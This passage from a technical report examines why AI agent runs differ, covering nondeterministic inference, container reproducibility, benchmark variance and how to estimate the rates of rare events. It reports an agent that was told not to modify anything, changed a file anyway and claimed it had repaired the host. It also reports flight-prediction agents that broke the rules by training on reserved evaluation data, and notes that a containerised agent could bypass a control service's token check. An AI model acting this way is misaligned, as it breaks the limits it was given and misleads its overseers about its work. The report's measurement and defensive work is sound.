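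Determinism can also slow down requests that don't need it. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) ran 11 requests together on SGLang and got 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 needed a deterministic answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and the rate fell to 415.

All of these figures come from groups with a stake in the results. Thinking Machines Lab, LMSYS and EigenAI measured their own software, and Zhao's and Gond's teams each developed an alternative to batch-invariant kernels. The tests also used different models, hardware and workloads, so an operator should measure the slowdown on its own traffic before deciding that it is too large.

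LLM-42, the system from Gond's team, generates text with the fast kernels, and a verifier then recomputes a fixed-size window of recent tokens, always adding numbers in the same order. If a token differs, the system discards everything from that point and generates it again. More than half of the requests in the team's tests needed no correction, and requests that do not need determinism skip the check. CoRun processes each prompt on its own, then pads the batch with dummy entries so that its size never changes. Its throughput was 15% to 324% higher than that of the batch-invariant mode, but with only one or two active requests, most of its computation goes to padding, so it suits large test suites better than a single agent.

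### How well the deterministic modes work

Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested whether the deterministic modes produce identical logits when the server varies other things as well as the batch size. They tested vLLM 0.28.0 and SGLang 0.5.19, each with two attention kernels (FlashAttention 3 and Triton), on two small models.

On Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four combinations matched in every comparison. The fourth, SGLang with Triton, matched when only the batch or the division of the prompt changed, but almost never when the team generated a response token by token and then submitted the same text as a prompt. An operator does much the same when sending a model the transcript of an old run to see what it would do next.

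On Gemma 3 4B, every combination failed in every category. The table gives the number of exact matches:

| Deterministic mode | Different batches | Prompt divided differently | Generated text resubmitted | Cached text reused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, FlashAttention 3 | 193 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 11 of 14 |
| vLLM, Triton | 242 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 192 of 384 | 13 of 14 |
| SGLang, FlashAttention 3 | 206 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 10 of 14 |
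| SGLang, Triton | 256 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 3 of 384 | 9 of 14 |

The comparison counts logits that differ only in their last bit as a mismatch, even though the model would nearly always choose the same token, so the table does not show how often the text would have changed. Gemma 3 is also missing from vLLM's list of tested models, which includes Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. An operator therefore can't assume that a deterministic mode works for a model nobody has tested with it.

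Vosti, the team's engine, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. It has a machine-checked proof that load and caching cannot change the logits, under stated assumptions about the compiler and other components. So far it runs on a single GPU, and it is slower than SGLang's deterministic modes.

### Expert routing, hardware and precision

Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Qin and colleagues point out that some designs limit how many tokens an expert accepts from a batch. Other users' tokens can then fill an expert, so that a token has to skip it, which changes the calculation itself and not just its rounding. Rounding could presumably also change which expert the router picks when their scores are close. But routing does not always add variation. The large Qwen model in the Feynman experiment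 is a mixture of experts, and its answers all matched once the kernels were batch-invariant.

The same model can also give different answers on different GPUs. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compared three NVIDIA GPUs, the A100, L40S and H100. Their specialised units for matrix arithmetic round differently from one generation to the next, in ways that NVIDIA does not officially document. Engines may also time several kernels on the local GPU and keep the fastest. The same search, run on all three GPUs, picked the same configuration for only three of nine typical matrix sizes. Repeating it on one GPU changed the choice for one of the nine, because near-equal candidates ranked differently from one timing to the next.

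Batch-invariant kernels fix the order of arithmetic on only one kind of GPU, so results can still differ between kinds. Cooper and colleagues wrote kernels that use only standardised arithmetic in a fixed order, and the matrix multiplications they tested matched bit for bit on all three GPUs. The other parts of the model still ran on ordinary kernels.

Precision determines how large the rounding errors are. Models often run in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps few significant digits, while the 32-bit format FP32 keeps many more. As an example, Yuan and colleagues add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In BF16 the total is 1.0078 if the two small numbers are added first and exactly 1 otherwise. In FP32 both orders give the same result.

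Yuan's team then ran four models at temperature 0 under 12 conditions, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. On a set of competition mathematics problems in BF16, one reasoning model (a model that writes out long working before it answers) had a standard deviation in accuracy of about 9 percentage points across the conditions. Its answer length had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens. In FP32 both figures were zero. Other models and tests still showed small differences in FP32, so higher precision makes divergence rarer but doesn't rule it out. Higher precision also needs more memory and time.

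### Why long runs diverge more

Even a very small chance of a changed token adds up over a long run. If each token had an independent chance p of changing, the chance of at least one change in n tokens would be:

```
P(at least one change) = 1 − (1 − p)^n
```

With p = 1 in 10,000, this gives:

| Tokens in the run | Chance that the run diverges |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 5,000 | 39% |
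| 20,000 | 86% |

This is only an illustration. Real changes are not independent, because they cluster where two tokens nearly tie, and their rate depends on the model and the prompt. At the rate used here, about 90% of 1,000-token answers would match a given reference answer, but in the Feynman experiment no single version made up more than 7.8% of the answers.

To measure how long answers stay the same, Gond and colleagues ran 350 requests on Llama 3.1 8B, first one at a time and then on a loaded server, with 512 tokens per answer. Typically the first few hundred tokens matched, and some answers matched throughout. After the first difference, most pairs of answers had almost no further run of matching tokens.

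Bjarnason and colleagues found that full agent runs of the same task usually diverge within the first few percent of their tokens. Many of the differences are harmless, such as "Queens, New York" in one run and "New York City" in another. Others change a search phrase or a file name, so the agent then reads something different.

### What the operator of a hosted model cannot control

An operator that runs a model on its own machines can choose the engine, GPUs, precision and model files, and keep copies of the software. If it rents the model over the internet instead, the provider controls all of this, and the operator cannot see the batch its request was in or install batch-invariant kernels.

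Fewer studies have measured hosted services directly than have tested open models. Bjarnason and colleagues ran Devstral-2 at temperature 0 through the API of its developer, Mistral. The share of tasks it solved still varied between runs, though the tools may have contributed to the variation. Zhao and colleagues cite an earlier study of hosted models in which the best and worst scores on a task differed by up to 70% across repeated runs with supposedly deterministic settings.

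The model itself may change, because the provider decides which model the name in a request refers to. The provider could install a new version under the old name, lower the precision to save memory, or send some requests to another model when demand is high, all without an error message. Requesting a dated version helps if the provider promises to keep that version fixed, but a fixed version can still run on different GPUs and kernels over time.

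If the response names the model that answered, the operator should store that name next to the requested one. The two may differ because the requested name was an alias for a particular version, or because the provider sent the request to a different model. Even if they match, the software behind the name may have changed.

A service may offer no sampling seed, restrict the temperature for certain models, or accept both settings without guaranteeing a repeatable result. The operator has to check both the provider's current documentation for the exact model and the settings that the harness sends. The logs in Khatchadourian's experiments recorded those settings incorrectly. On a service without batch invariance, a seed fixes the random numbers used in sampling, but the model's probabilities can still vary between runs.

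Hidden reasoning also makes it hard to find where two runs diverged. Suppose a model writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning and then a ten-token command, and the provider returns only the command. At the illustrative rate of 1 changed token in 10,000, the chance of at least one change is 39% in the reasoning and 0.1% in the command. If two runs produce different commands, they therefore most likely diverged in the reasoning, which the operator never received. A summary of the reasoning may suggest what changed but can't show the first token that differed.

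### Identical tokens need identical inputs

Deterministic inference is meant to give the same output for the same prompt on the same system, but a prompt can change without anyone editing it. Cooper and colleagues ran into this while comparing GPUs using Llama 3.2, whose standard template inserts the current date into the instructions at the start of the prompt. When a series of tests ran past midnight, the model received different tokens for what looked like the same request. This changed the measured rate of divergence between GPUs by as much as 37.6%, which would have looked like a hardware effect if the researchers had not noticed the changing date and held it constant.

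Tool results add many more places where an agent's prompt can differ between runs. If the agent runs a test suite that prints "finished in 0.42 seconds" on Monday and "finished in 0.43 seconds" on Tuesday, the two prompts differ from that line onwards. Even a deterministic inference engine may then produce a different next command.

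## What a container holds constant and what it does not

Running an agent in a container removes some of these differences, and many people expect it to remove all of them. *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility* (Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann, 2026) reviews what researchers have written about Docker, a widely used container system, and reports a claim that it "guarantees full computational reproducibility". Developers now make similar claims about agents. SciTeX, a software project whose agent container (sac) starts a Claude Code agent from a single specification file, describes such agents as "Reproducible, version-controlled".

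A container holds its starting files constant as long as the operator keeps the finished image. It much less reliably holds constant what the agent encounters after the container starts.

### What an image hash fixes

A container starts from an image, a read-only snapshot of files that usually includes system programs, libraries, a language interpreter such as Python, and the operator's own code. Each Docker image has a digest, which is a hash, or short fingerprint, computed from the image's contents that changes if even one byte changes. Two containers whose images have the same digest start with identical files, so if a script behaves differently in them, the cause lies outside the image.

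The image's hash does not cover the processor or the host's operating-system kernel, which the container uses. It also does not cover anything added after the container starts. In the invented maintenance run, the first approved command was "pip install -r requirements.txt", which downloads Python packages. If requirements.txt names a package without a version, pip normally installs the newest compatible version, so next month's run could use different code with the same image.

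Many operators keep the recipe for an image, called a Dockerfile, and rebuild the image when they need it. Malka's team tested this by rerunning 5,298 builds that had succeeded on GitHub between July and October 2023. Less than two years later, 72% still produced an image, but none of the rebuilt images had its original hash. A changed timestamp is enough to change the hash, so the versions of the installed packages are a better guide to behaviour. The team could compare packages in 1,096 pairs of original and rebuilt images, and only 70 pairs had every package at the same version. In half of the pairs, at least 22.6% of the packages had changed version or were missing from one image.

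*It's Not Just Timestamps* (Solarin, 2026) similarly found that, in a sample of 2,000 GitHub repositories, 2.7% of the recipes that produced an image produced an identical one when built again. Changing the build settings raised this to about 21%. Leftover caches, log files and unpinned package versions caused many of the remaining differences.

Keeping the image avoids the problem, but the operator has to store it. Of 3,620 old images that Malka's team could trace to a public address, 2,079 were no longer accessible.

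### Same image, same specification

SciTeX's container uses Apptainer, a container system common on shared research computers, which packs an image into one file. SciTeX's *Container Isolation in sac* lists ten ways the host or an earlier run can affect an agent despite the container. It attributes most of them to Apptainer's defaults, which favour convenience. By default, the user's home folder appears inside the container, nearly all environment variables carry over, and the container shares the host's network. The paper explains how each of the ten works but doesn't measure how often each one changes a result.

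The writable layer is the clearest example of what a container does not hold constant. The image is read-only, so Apptainer can store an agent's changes in a separate file, called an overlay, which survives when the container stops. Suppose the maintenance agent runs on Monday with an empty overlay. It reads the wiki page about test accounts and saves a note that they have no logins. On Tuesday the operator starts the same image with the same specification and the same overlay. The agent finds its note, skips the wiki page and misses a correction that someone made to the page overnight. SciTeX warns that an overlay can also preserve downloaded packages and an earlier conversation with the model.

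Environment variables are named values that a program receives when it starts, such as the user's language or the list of folders to search for commands. If the host's list changes, the command "python" may run a different program. Folders mounted from the host can also change between runs, and they can contain symbolic links, which are small files that point to another location.

SciTeX's *ADR* (2026), a record of design decisions, describes an incident that such a link caused in May 2026. An agent was checking a software project in a mounted folder, where a link pointed to a copy of Python under /opt. Inside the container, the link led to the container's own /opt folder, which had nothing at that path. Although the prompt had told it not to modify anything, the agent created a new link there and reported that it had repaired the host. The change existed only in the overlay, so a second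 run would have met the original fault if it started with a fresh overlay, but not if it reused the same one.

Even the image can change while its name stays the same. The example specification in SciTeX's *Quickstart* gives the image as a file path, the model as "sonnet" and the session as "continue-or-new". Someone could replace the file at that path, the provider could point "sonnet" to a newer model, and the session setting suggests that a run may continue an earlier conversation. An image can also contain details of the machine it was built on, such as user accounts or absolute paths, which may not suit another host. According to SciTeX, Apptainer's isolation also differs between versions, so operators should record the version they ran.

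### What the hardened defaults close

After the incident, SciTeX reversed several of Apptainer's defaults. The agent container now starts without the host's home directory or temporary directories, clears the host's environment variables, and gives every agent the same home directory path, /home/agent. If the operator hasn't specified an overlay, the agent's changes are held in memory and disappear when it stops. The agent starts only if two checks confirm that it lacks full administrator rights and that its home directory path is correct.

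With these defaults, agents that relied on files in the user's home folder stop working until the operator mounts the files explicitly. An operator can restore the old behaviour with one setting, but SciTeX then excludes the run from Clew, its system for verifying reproducibility.

The default settings don't clear an overlay named in the specification. SciTeX keeps overlays for its own auditing agents so that they don't have to reinstall packages at every start. Its commands for resetting overlays are planned but not yet implemented.

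Each agent also publishes a machine-readable description, called an AgentCard, so that outsiders can check how it was isolated. The card's isolation section lists the overall level, whether the files and environment variables are separate from the host's, the home address, the checks passed, any exceptions, and the number of mounted folders. It has no field for the image's hash, the overlay's hash, the Apptainer version, the network mode or the model. Two agents could therefore publish identical isolation sections while running different images with different leftovers from earlier runs. An operator who wants to repeat a run has to record the missing items elsewhere.

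### The shared network

The hardened container still shares the host's network, which SciTeX describes as a known limitation. An agent inside it can therefore reach every service listening at 127.0.0.1, a private address that programs on one machine often use to communicate and that other machines can't reach. According to SciTeX, this includes sac's own control service, which checks for a password-like token, and the agent can bypass that check.

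SciTeX left network access open because its agents use the same address to exchange messages and to reach their tools. Cutting off the network entirely would also cut off the Claude model. A separate network with a list of permitted destinations would solve both problems, but SciTeX must first change how its services connect. It has planned that change but not yet released it.

This exposure affects repeatability as well as security. A run can change because another agent sent a message or someone restarted a tool on the host, even if the image, specification and AgentCard stay the same.

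*AGENTS4D* (Zhou, Ke and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of agent safety, separated runs more thoroughly. It gave every run a new container, workspace and session, and its own project on the code-hosting service. Controlled services replaced the websites, email and messaging that the tasks needed. However, the containers could still reach the public internet, so an agent that looked for information outside the task could find something different each time.

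### Memory limits and server load

An image does not determine how much memory or processor time a container receives. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents solve by typing commands. Anthropic kept the Claude model, harness and tasks the same and changed only the resource limits, in six steps from the benchmark's recommended amounts to no limit.

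With more resources, failures caused by the infrastructure fell from 5.8% to 0.5%, and the success rate rose by 6 percentage points. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the extra memory mainly stopped the system from killing containers during brief peaks, and the success rate changed no more than chance would explain. Beyond that, agents began to succeed with methods that tighter limits had made impossible. In a statistics task, for instance, some models began by installing several large Python packages. Under tight limits, the container ran out of memory before they had written any code, whereas models that wrote the calculation from scratch could continue.

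The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, which uses bugs from real projects. Five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic also noticed that success rates varied with the time of day, possibly because its model service responded more slowly at busy hours, but it did not measure this formally.

Anthropic recommends giving each task's container a guaranteed amount of memory and a higher limit at which the system stops it. Terminal-Bench 4.0 adopted Anthropic's method for choosing time, processor and memory limits. It has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0, though its maintainers also repaired some tasks and removed others.

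### Remedies and what they cost

An operator can fix most of these conditions, but each remedy takes work or removes something that the live system has:

| What can vary | Remedy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Image | Name it by digest and keep a copy | Storage, and no automatic security fixes |
| Packages installed later | A lock file, which lists the exact version of every package | Someone has to update the list |
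| Writable layer | Delete it after each run, or save a copy and record its hash | Slower starts, or more storage |
| Environment variables | Clear them and pass in a stated list | Programs that need an unlisted value fail |
| Mounted folders | Mount a read-only snapshot | The agent needs somewhere else to write |
| Container software and hardware | Use one version and one type of machine | Delayed updates and less choice of machines |
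| Network responses | Serve recorded responses | New requests have no recorded answer |
| Time | A virtual clock | Real delays disappear from the test |
| Random numbers | Fix the seed in each program | Every run tests the same draw |
| Parallel processes | Run them one at a time | Slower runs, and no faults from overlapping work |
| Agent memory | Start empty, or restore a saved copy | The agent loses what it has learned since |
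| Other agents | Give each run its own copy of shared services | More computing, and no interactions between agents |

Some remedies work only in combination. Deleting the writable layer removes the files left over from Monday's run, but it also removes the packages the agent installed that day. Without a lock file, the agent may install newer versions on Tuesday, which introduces another difference between the runs.

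Pinned versions also become outdated. If the operator fixes an image by its digest and a security fault later turns up in one of its libraries, the old library stays until somebody changes the digest. Malka and colleagues therefore found that some writers recommend exact versions while others recommend labels that move to the latest update. In their sample, following the usual advice was only weakly related to how well an image could be rebuilt. They suggest that operators who need stronger guarantees consider package managers such as Nix and Guix, which can produce Docker images but require a different way of working.

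Snapshots are useful when an agent has changed its environment in ways nobody wrote down. SciTeX's *Apptainer Images* describes commands that turn a modified environment into a new read-only image and switch back to an earlier one. Building SciTeX's basic image takes about 15 to 25 minutes, so restoring a saved one is also faster than rebuilding. A snapshot of the container doesn't include the customer database, which runs elsewhere and has to be copied separately at the same moment.

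Fixing one seed may not be enough, because each program in the container may have its own source of randomness. Python, for example, can print the same set of names in a different order each time it starts. If the agent's script takes the first five accounts from such a set, it will choose different accounts on different runs. The operator can fix Python's seed, but other programs need their own settings. A fixed order may also let the script pass every test because the account that would break it is never among the first five.

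Recorded responses are most useful when the agent makes the same requests again. If the recording contains the wiki page "test accounts" and the agent requests "test accounts (old)", the operator has to return an error or let the request through to the live wiki. An error may cause the agent to do something it would not otherwise have done. If the request goes through, the live page may have changed since the recording.

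### ContractBench

Wang, He and colleagues (2026) fixed several of these conditions together in *CONTRACTBENCH* and reported how much the results still varied. The benchmark has 33 tasks in which an agent must pass on something a service gave it, such as a login token, without altering it and before it expires. In one example, the agent receives three download links that last 10, 30 and 60 seconds, and each download takes 8 seconds. If the agent uses the 10-second link first, the downloads start at 0, 8 and 16 seconds and all succeed, but if it leaves that link until last, the link expires before the agent uses it.

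ContractBench uses a virtual clock, which counts simulated seconds, so whether the link expires depends on the order in which the agent chooses to act. With an ordinary clock, a slow response from the model's provider could also make it expire. A seed fixes the other random parts of each task, such as the contents of tokens. All models ran at temperature 0. The team recorded the exact model names it requested, but some of them, such as "gpt-5.1", do not include a date.

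Of the 733 model-task pairs with repeated runs, 86.6% gave the same result in every run. Runs count as agreeing if their outcomes match, even if the agent took different steps, and consistent failure counts as agreement. Two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4, failed every task in every run, and no model ever passed the task that requires an agent to preserve a very long web address through a conversation.

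The other 13.4% comes to about 98 pairs. In Wang and colleagues' counts, eight tasks with tight time limits, request limits or long sequences of tokens account for 43 of these varying pairs, or about 44%, and the other 25 tasks account for about 55. These counts only partly support their claims that the eight tasks account for most of the variation and that the other 25 are essentially deterministic.

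Results also varied by model. Claude Opus 4.6 gave mixed results on one of 33 tasks, and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 15. Expecting 86.6% from any agent in a controlled environment would be too pessimistic for Claude and far too optimistic for Gemini.

Wang and colleagues argue that, because the environment and scoring were fixed, the remaining variation came from the agents' choices under time pressure. But they reached most of the leading models through outside providers, where batch effects can change a model's output even at temperature 0. Each run was also limited to 600 seconds of real time, so a slow provider could still have caused a run to end early. The experiment shows that results can vary substantially even in a controlled environment. The team did not report the same tasks under an ordinary clock, so it is unclear how much the virtual clock helped.

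### When a frozen environment stops matching the live one

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their clock "trades realism for reproducibility" and advise operators to test under real timing as well. An agent may handle every expiring token correctly in simulated time and still fail in real use, where a provider can take half a minute to respond.

Simulated services can differ from real ones in behaviour as well as speed. *AGENTCANARY* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) criticises security benchmarks whose simplified services don't reproduce realistic sequences of tool calls, changing state or authentic data formats. For example, a simulated email service might confirm that it sent a message without adding the message to the sent folder. An agent that checks the folder would conclude that sending had failed and might send the message again, which it would not do with the real service. Li's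 team has a reason to criticise other benchmarks, because it built a competing one with working tools and persistent state, but the problem is easy to see in any test where the agent's later steps depend on its earlier ones.

A frozen environment also becomes less representative as the live one changes. If the invented company copies its customer table in March and the faulty import blanks some customers' logins in June, the agent could pass every rerun on the copy and still delete paying customers from the live table. The company can use the old copy to test whether a new model version behaves differently under the same conditions. To estimate what the agent will do next week, the company needs a recent copy, along with the wiki pages, packages and response times that the agent will encounter.

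## Measuring how much behaviour varies

An operator who fixes the image, packages and clock will usually still see the agent behave differently between runs. To measure this variation, the operator has to run the agent repeatedly under the same stated conditions and count how often each behaviour occurs. Twenty runs can show that an agent usually completes its task, but they cannot rule out a harmful action that occurs once in a hundred runs.

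### Ten runs of the same 500 tasks

Bjarnason and colleagues measured this variation on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 reported problems from public software projects. Automated tests decide whether the agent solved each one. They combined three open models with two harnesses and two temperatures (zero and the model's recommended setting), and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times. This produced 60,000 trajectories and 1.88 million tool calls.

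Developers often publish the share of tasks an agent solves in a single pass through such a set. Across ten identical runs, the lowest and highest shares differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. For example, Qwen3-32B in the R2E-Gym harness solved between 21.4% and 26.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature. A developer who ran an old and a new version once each could therefore report a three-point gain even if the agent had not improved.

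The table gives the average share of tasks solved, followed by the standard deviation, which measures how far single runs typically fall from the average:

| Model | Harness | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
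| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

Temperature 0 did not reduce the standard deviation in any row, and in four rows it was higher. Those increases could be chance, because ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (Roig, 2025) gives the relative uncertainty of a standard deviation from R runs as about 1/√(2(R − 1)), which is 24% for ten runs and 50% for three.

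Runs diverged later at temperature 0 than at temperature 1. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the first differing token typically came at position 56 rather than position 5. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B had to add a method to a class in Django, a web framework. The runs matched for 93 tokens of reasoning, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file, put the new method in the wrong place and broke the program. The second searched the whole directory, and its fix passed the tests.

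### pass@k and pass^k

To find out how often such differences change the result, the operator needs repeated runs of each task. Two measures summarise them: pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. The operator doesn't know the agent's true chance of success, only that it succeeded c times in m runs. It can estimate both measures by considering every possible group of k runs out of the m:

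```
pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)
pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

C(a, b) = number of ways to choose b items from a (0 if b is larger than a)
```

Suppose the maintenance agent completes a task correctly in 8 of 10 runs. There are 252 possible groups of five runs, and 56 of them contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^5 is 56/252, or about 22%. Only two runs failed, so every group of five contains at least one success, and the estimate of pass@5 is 100%.

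For a single task, these estimates are very rough. With 7 successes instead of 8, the estimate of pass^5 would be 8%, and with 9 it would be 50%. Averaging over many tasks removes much of this error.

Bjarnason and colleagues averaged their results over all 500 tasks. For DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym at temperature 1, pass@1 was 34.4%, pass@5 (at least one success in five attempts) was 52.9% and pass^5 (success in all five) was 15.5%. If every task had had the same 34.4% chance of success, pass@5 would have been 88% and pass^5 about 0.5%. The measured figures are much closer together because the agent solves some tasks nearly every time and others almost never. The gap between pass@5 and pass^5 means that on about 37% of the tasks, some of the five attempts would succeed and others would fail.

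For Devstral-2 in nano-agent, pass@5 (at least one success in five attempts) was 76.2% and pass^5 (success in all five) was 49.1%, so about 27% of tasks would give mixed results. The harness mattered more than retries for this model. At temperature 0, five attempts in R2E-Gym raised its success rate by 24.9 points to about 60%, still below its 63.8% with one attempt in nano-agent.

All three models failed at least a third of the tasks. An agent that solves nearly every task has less room to vary, so these spreads may not apply to stronger models.

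### Confidence intervals from few runs

An operator should report a confidence interval with any rate it measures. A 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated experiments. For x events in n runs, the Wilson interval works reasonably well even when n is small:

```
p = x / n,  z = 1.96

lower, upper = [ p + z²/(2n) ± z × sqrt( p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n)
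```

If an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs, the 95% Wilson interval for its success rate is 49% to 94%. An agent with a 49% success rate would succeed five times in a row about 3% of the time, and one with a 94% rate would do so nearly three quarters of the time. Ten runs are therefore too few to tell whether the agent is reliable enough to work unattended.

Roig gives the interval for an average score over a whole set of tasks as a ± t × s/√R, where a and s are the average and standard deviation of the scores from R runs, and t is a multiplier that grows as R shrinks. For DeepSWE-preview's ten runs in R2E-Gym at temperature 1, t is 2.26 and the interval is 33.3% to 35.5%. With the same average and standard deviation from only three runs, t would be 4.30 and the interval 30.7% to 38.1%. Both intervals apply only to reruns of the same 500 tasks, not to how the agent would do on different ones.

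### Steady averages, unsteady tasks

Some teams have found little variation between runs. In *MM-ToolSandBox*, Ma, Feng and colleagues at Apple (2026) tested agents on 258 scenarios in which the agent must read information from images and act on it through simulated apps. They repeated the whole test three times for two models. The standard deviation of the success rate was 1.21 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for Kimi 2.6, and the ranking of the models did not change.

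Part of even this small variation came from the scoring. A language model judged whether each scenario had succeeded, and when Ma and colleagues ran the judge three times on unchanged recordings, the scores had standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.79 points. For Kimi, the judge alone appears to vary more than the agent and the judge together, most likely by chance because there were only three runs. Operators who score runs with a model should also rescore some unchanged recordings, or they may mistake the judge's inconsistency for the agent's.

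Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *ORAgentBench*, ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro three times on 107 planning problems, such as routing vehicles and scheduling staff. They describe the variation as modest, with a largest standard deviation of 6.5 points, for the pass rate on easy tasks. The counts for individual tasks are less reassuring:

| Difficulty | Tasks | Average pass rate | Passed at least once | Passed all three times |
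|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 32 | 39.6% | 18 | 7 |
| Medium | 41 | 28.5% | 18 | 6 |
| Hard | 34 | 13.7% | 11 | 1 |

Of the 47 tasks that the agent passed at least once, it passed only 14 every time. The average stayed fairly steady because a new failure on one task often offset a new success on another. MM-ToolSandBox's small deviations are averages too, so they don't show that the agents repeated their results on individual scenarios.

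Differences between runs on individual tasks also largely cancel out in the total score on SWE-bench Verified. If tasks vary independently, the expected number of tasks on which two runs disagree is twice the variance of the number solved. A standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points is 7.5 of the 500 tasks, so two runs would disagree on about 2 × 7.5², or 112, tasks. The steady average doesn't help an operator who depends on one particular task.

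### Fifty-two runs of one task

In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) studied a single task in depth. They asked each agent to improve a working program that predicts whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late. They then scored each agent's program on a million flights that no agent had seen. The score, AUC, is the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. The original program scored 0.7148.

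The main experiment combined three harnesses (pi, OpenCode and Hermes) with two models and ran each of the six pairings 52 times, for 312 runs. Every run had its own container, the same instructions and the same computing budget. Rerunning a finished program from scratch changed its score by only about 0.0002 in the cases checked, so nearly all of the variation in scores came from what the agents had written.

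Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's rules. Among the other 302, the average scores of the six pairings ranged from 0.7361 to 0.7456. That spread of 0.0095 is smaller than the typical standard deviation within one pairing, which was 0.0107. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared two harnesses on the same model using three runs of each, the weaker harness scored higher in 28% to 44% of the possible draws.

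They estimate the number of runs needed to tell two versions apart with a common approximation:

```
runs of each version = 16 × (standard deviation / difference)²
```

This number of runs gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. The widest gap between harnesses on one of the models was 0.0039, which would take about 113 runs of each harness to confirm. Bjarnason and colleagues use essentially the same formula. At their median standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a two-point gain takes about 9 runs of each agent, with each run covering all 500 tasks. Detecting a one-point gain takes about 36 such runs, because halving the difference quadruples the number needed.

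Some questions need far fewer runs. Every run that obeyed the rules improved on the original program, so a handful would have been enough to show that the agents were useful. A few runs also helped in choosing which program to keep. The best of three runs, after rejecting any that broke the rules, typically scored 0.0081 higher than a single run, which is nearly as much as the 0.0091 gained by switching from one of the models to a larger one.

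### Rare harmful actions

The ten runs that broke the rules show how an average can hide unwanted behaviour. In five of them, the agent trained its program on data that the rules reserved for evaluation. In the other five, the program used information from the whole batch of flights it was scoring, which the rules also forbade. The seven highest scores in the experiment all came from these ten runs, so an operator who kept only the best result would have selected a run that broke the rules.

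Ten violations in 312 runs is a rate of 3.2%, with a 95% interval of 1.8% to 5.8%. But that rate combines different harnesses and models. Two pairings had no violations in 52 runs each, while Hermes on GLM-5.3 Flash had five in 52. An operator that uses only Hermes with that model should start from that pairing's rate of 9.6%, with a 95% interval of roughly 4% to 21%.

Counts like these also depend on how well the operator can detect the behaviour. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran two automatic checks on every finished program, then read each flagged case and cleared seven. A simpler check for suspicious differences between two scores would have wrongly excluded two acceptable runs and missed two that had trained on the reserved data.

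When the operator sees no harmful action at all, the rate may still be well above zero. Suppose the invented company reruns the migrate.py task 20 times on a restored database and the agent never deletes a customer's record. If the true rate of deletion is p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
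p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)
```

For 20 runs the bound is 13.9%, so the clean reruns are still compatible with an agent that deletes customer records about once in seven runs. For larger numbers of runs, 3/n is a good approximation of the bound, where n is the number of runs.

| Runs without the event | 95% upper bound on its rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 35 | 8.2% |
| 52 | 5.6% |
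| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The same table gives the number of runs an operator needs to see a rare event. An action that occurs in 8.2% of runs has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 35 runs. For the same chance of seeing an action that occurs in 1% of runs, an operator needs 299 runs, and at the flight experiment's rate of 3.2%, about 92.

The company would exaggerate the deletion rate if it added the original incident to its reruns and reported one deletion in 21, since that deletion is why it began counting. The reruns also need to reproduce the conditions that made the deletion possible. If an outdated wiki page misled the agent and someone has since corrected it, no number of reruns with the new page would show how the agent behaves with the old one.

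How low the bound must be depends on how often the agent runs. With a true rate of 1%, an agent that runs 200 times a year has an 87% chance of at least one harmful run per year. To show that the rate is below 1% before removing the approval step, the company needs 299 clean runs. An agent with a true rate of 0.5% meets that limit but would complete 299 runs without a harmful one only about 22% of the time. The company could plan a larger test that allows a few harmful runs, as long as it decides beforehand how many runs to do and how many harmful ones to allow.

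### Comparing two versions

When the operator changes the model or the harness, it can reduce the effect of chance by running both versions on the same cases and comparing them case by case. Suppose the old version passes 80 of 100 cases and the new one passes 84. If the operator treats these as two unrelated samples, the standard error of the four-point difference (its typical error from chance) is 5.4 points. A paired comparison uses only the cases where the results differ:

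```
standard error = sqrt( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n

b = cases only the new version passes
c = cases only the old version passes
n = total number of cases
```

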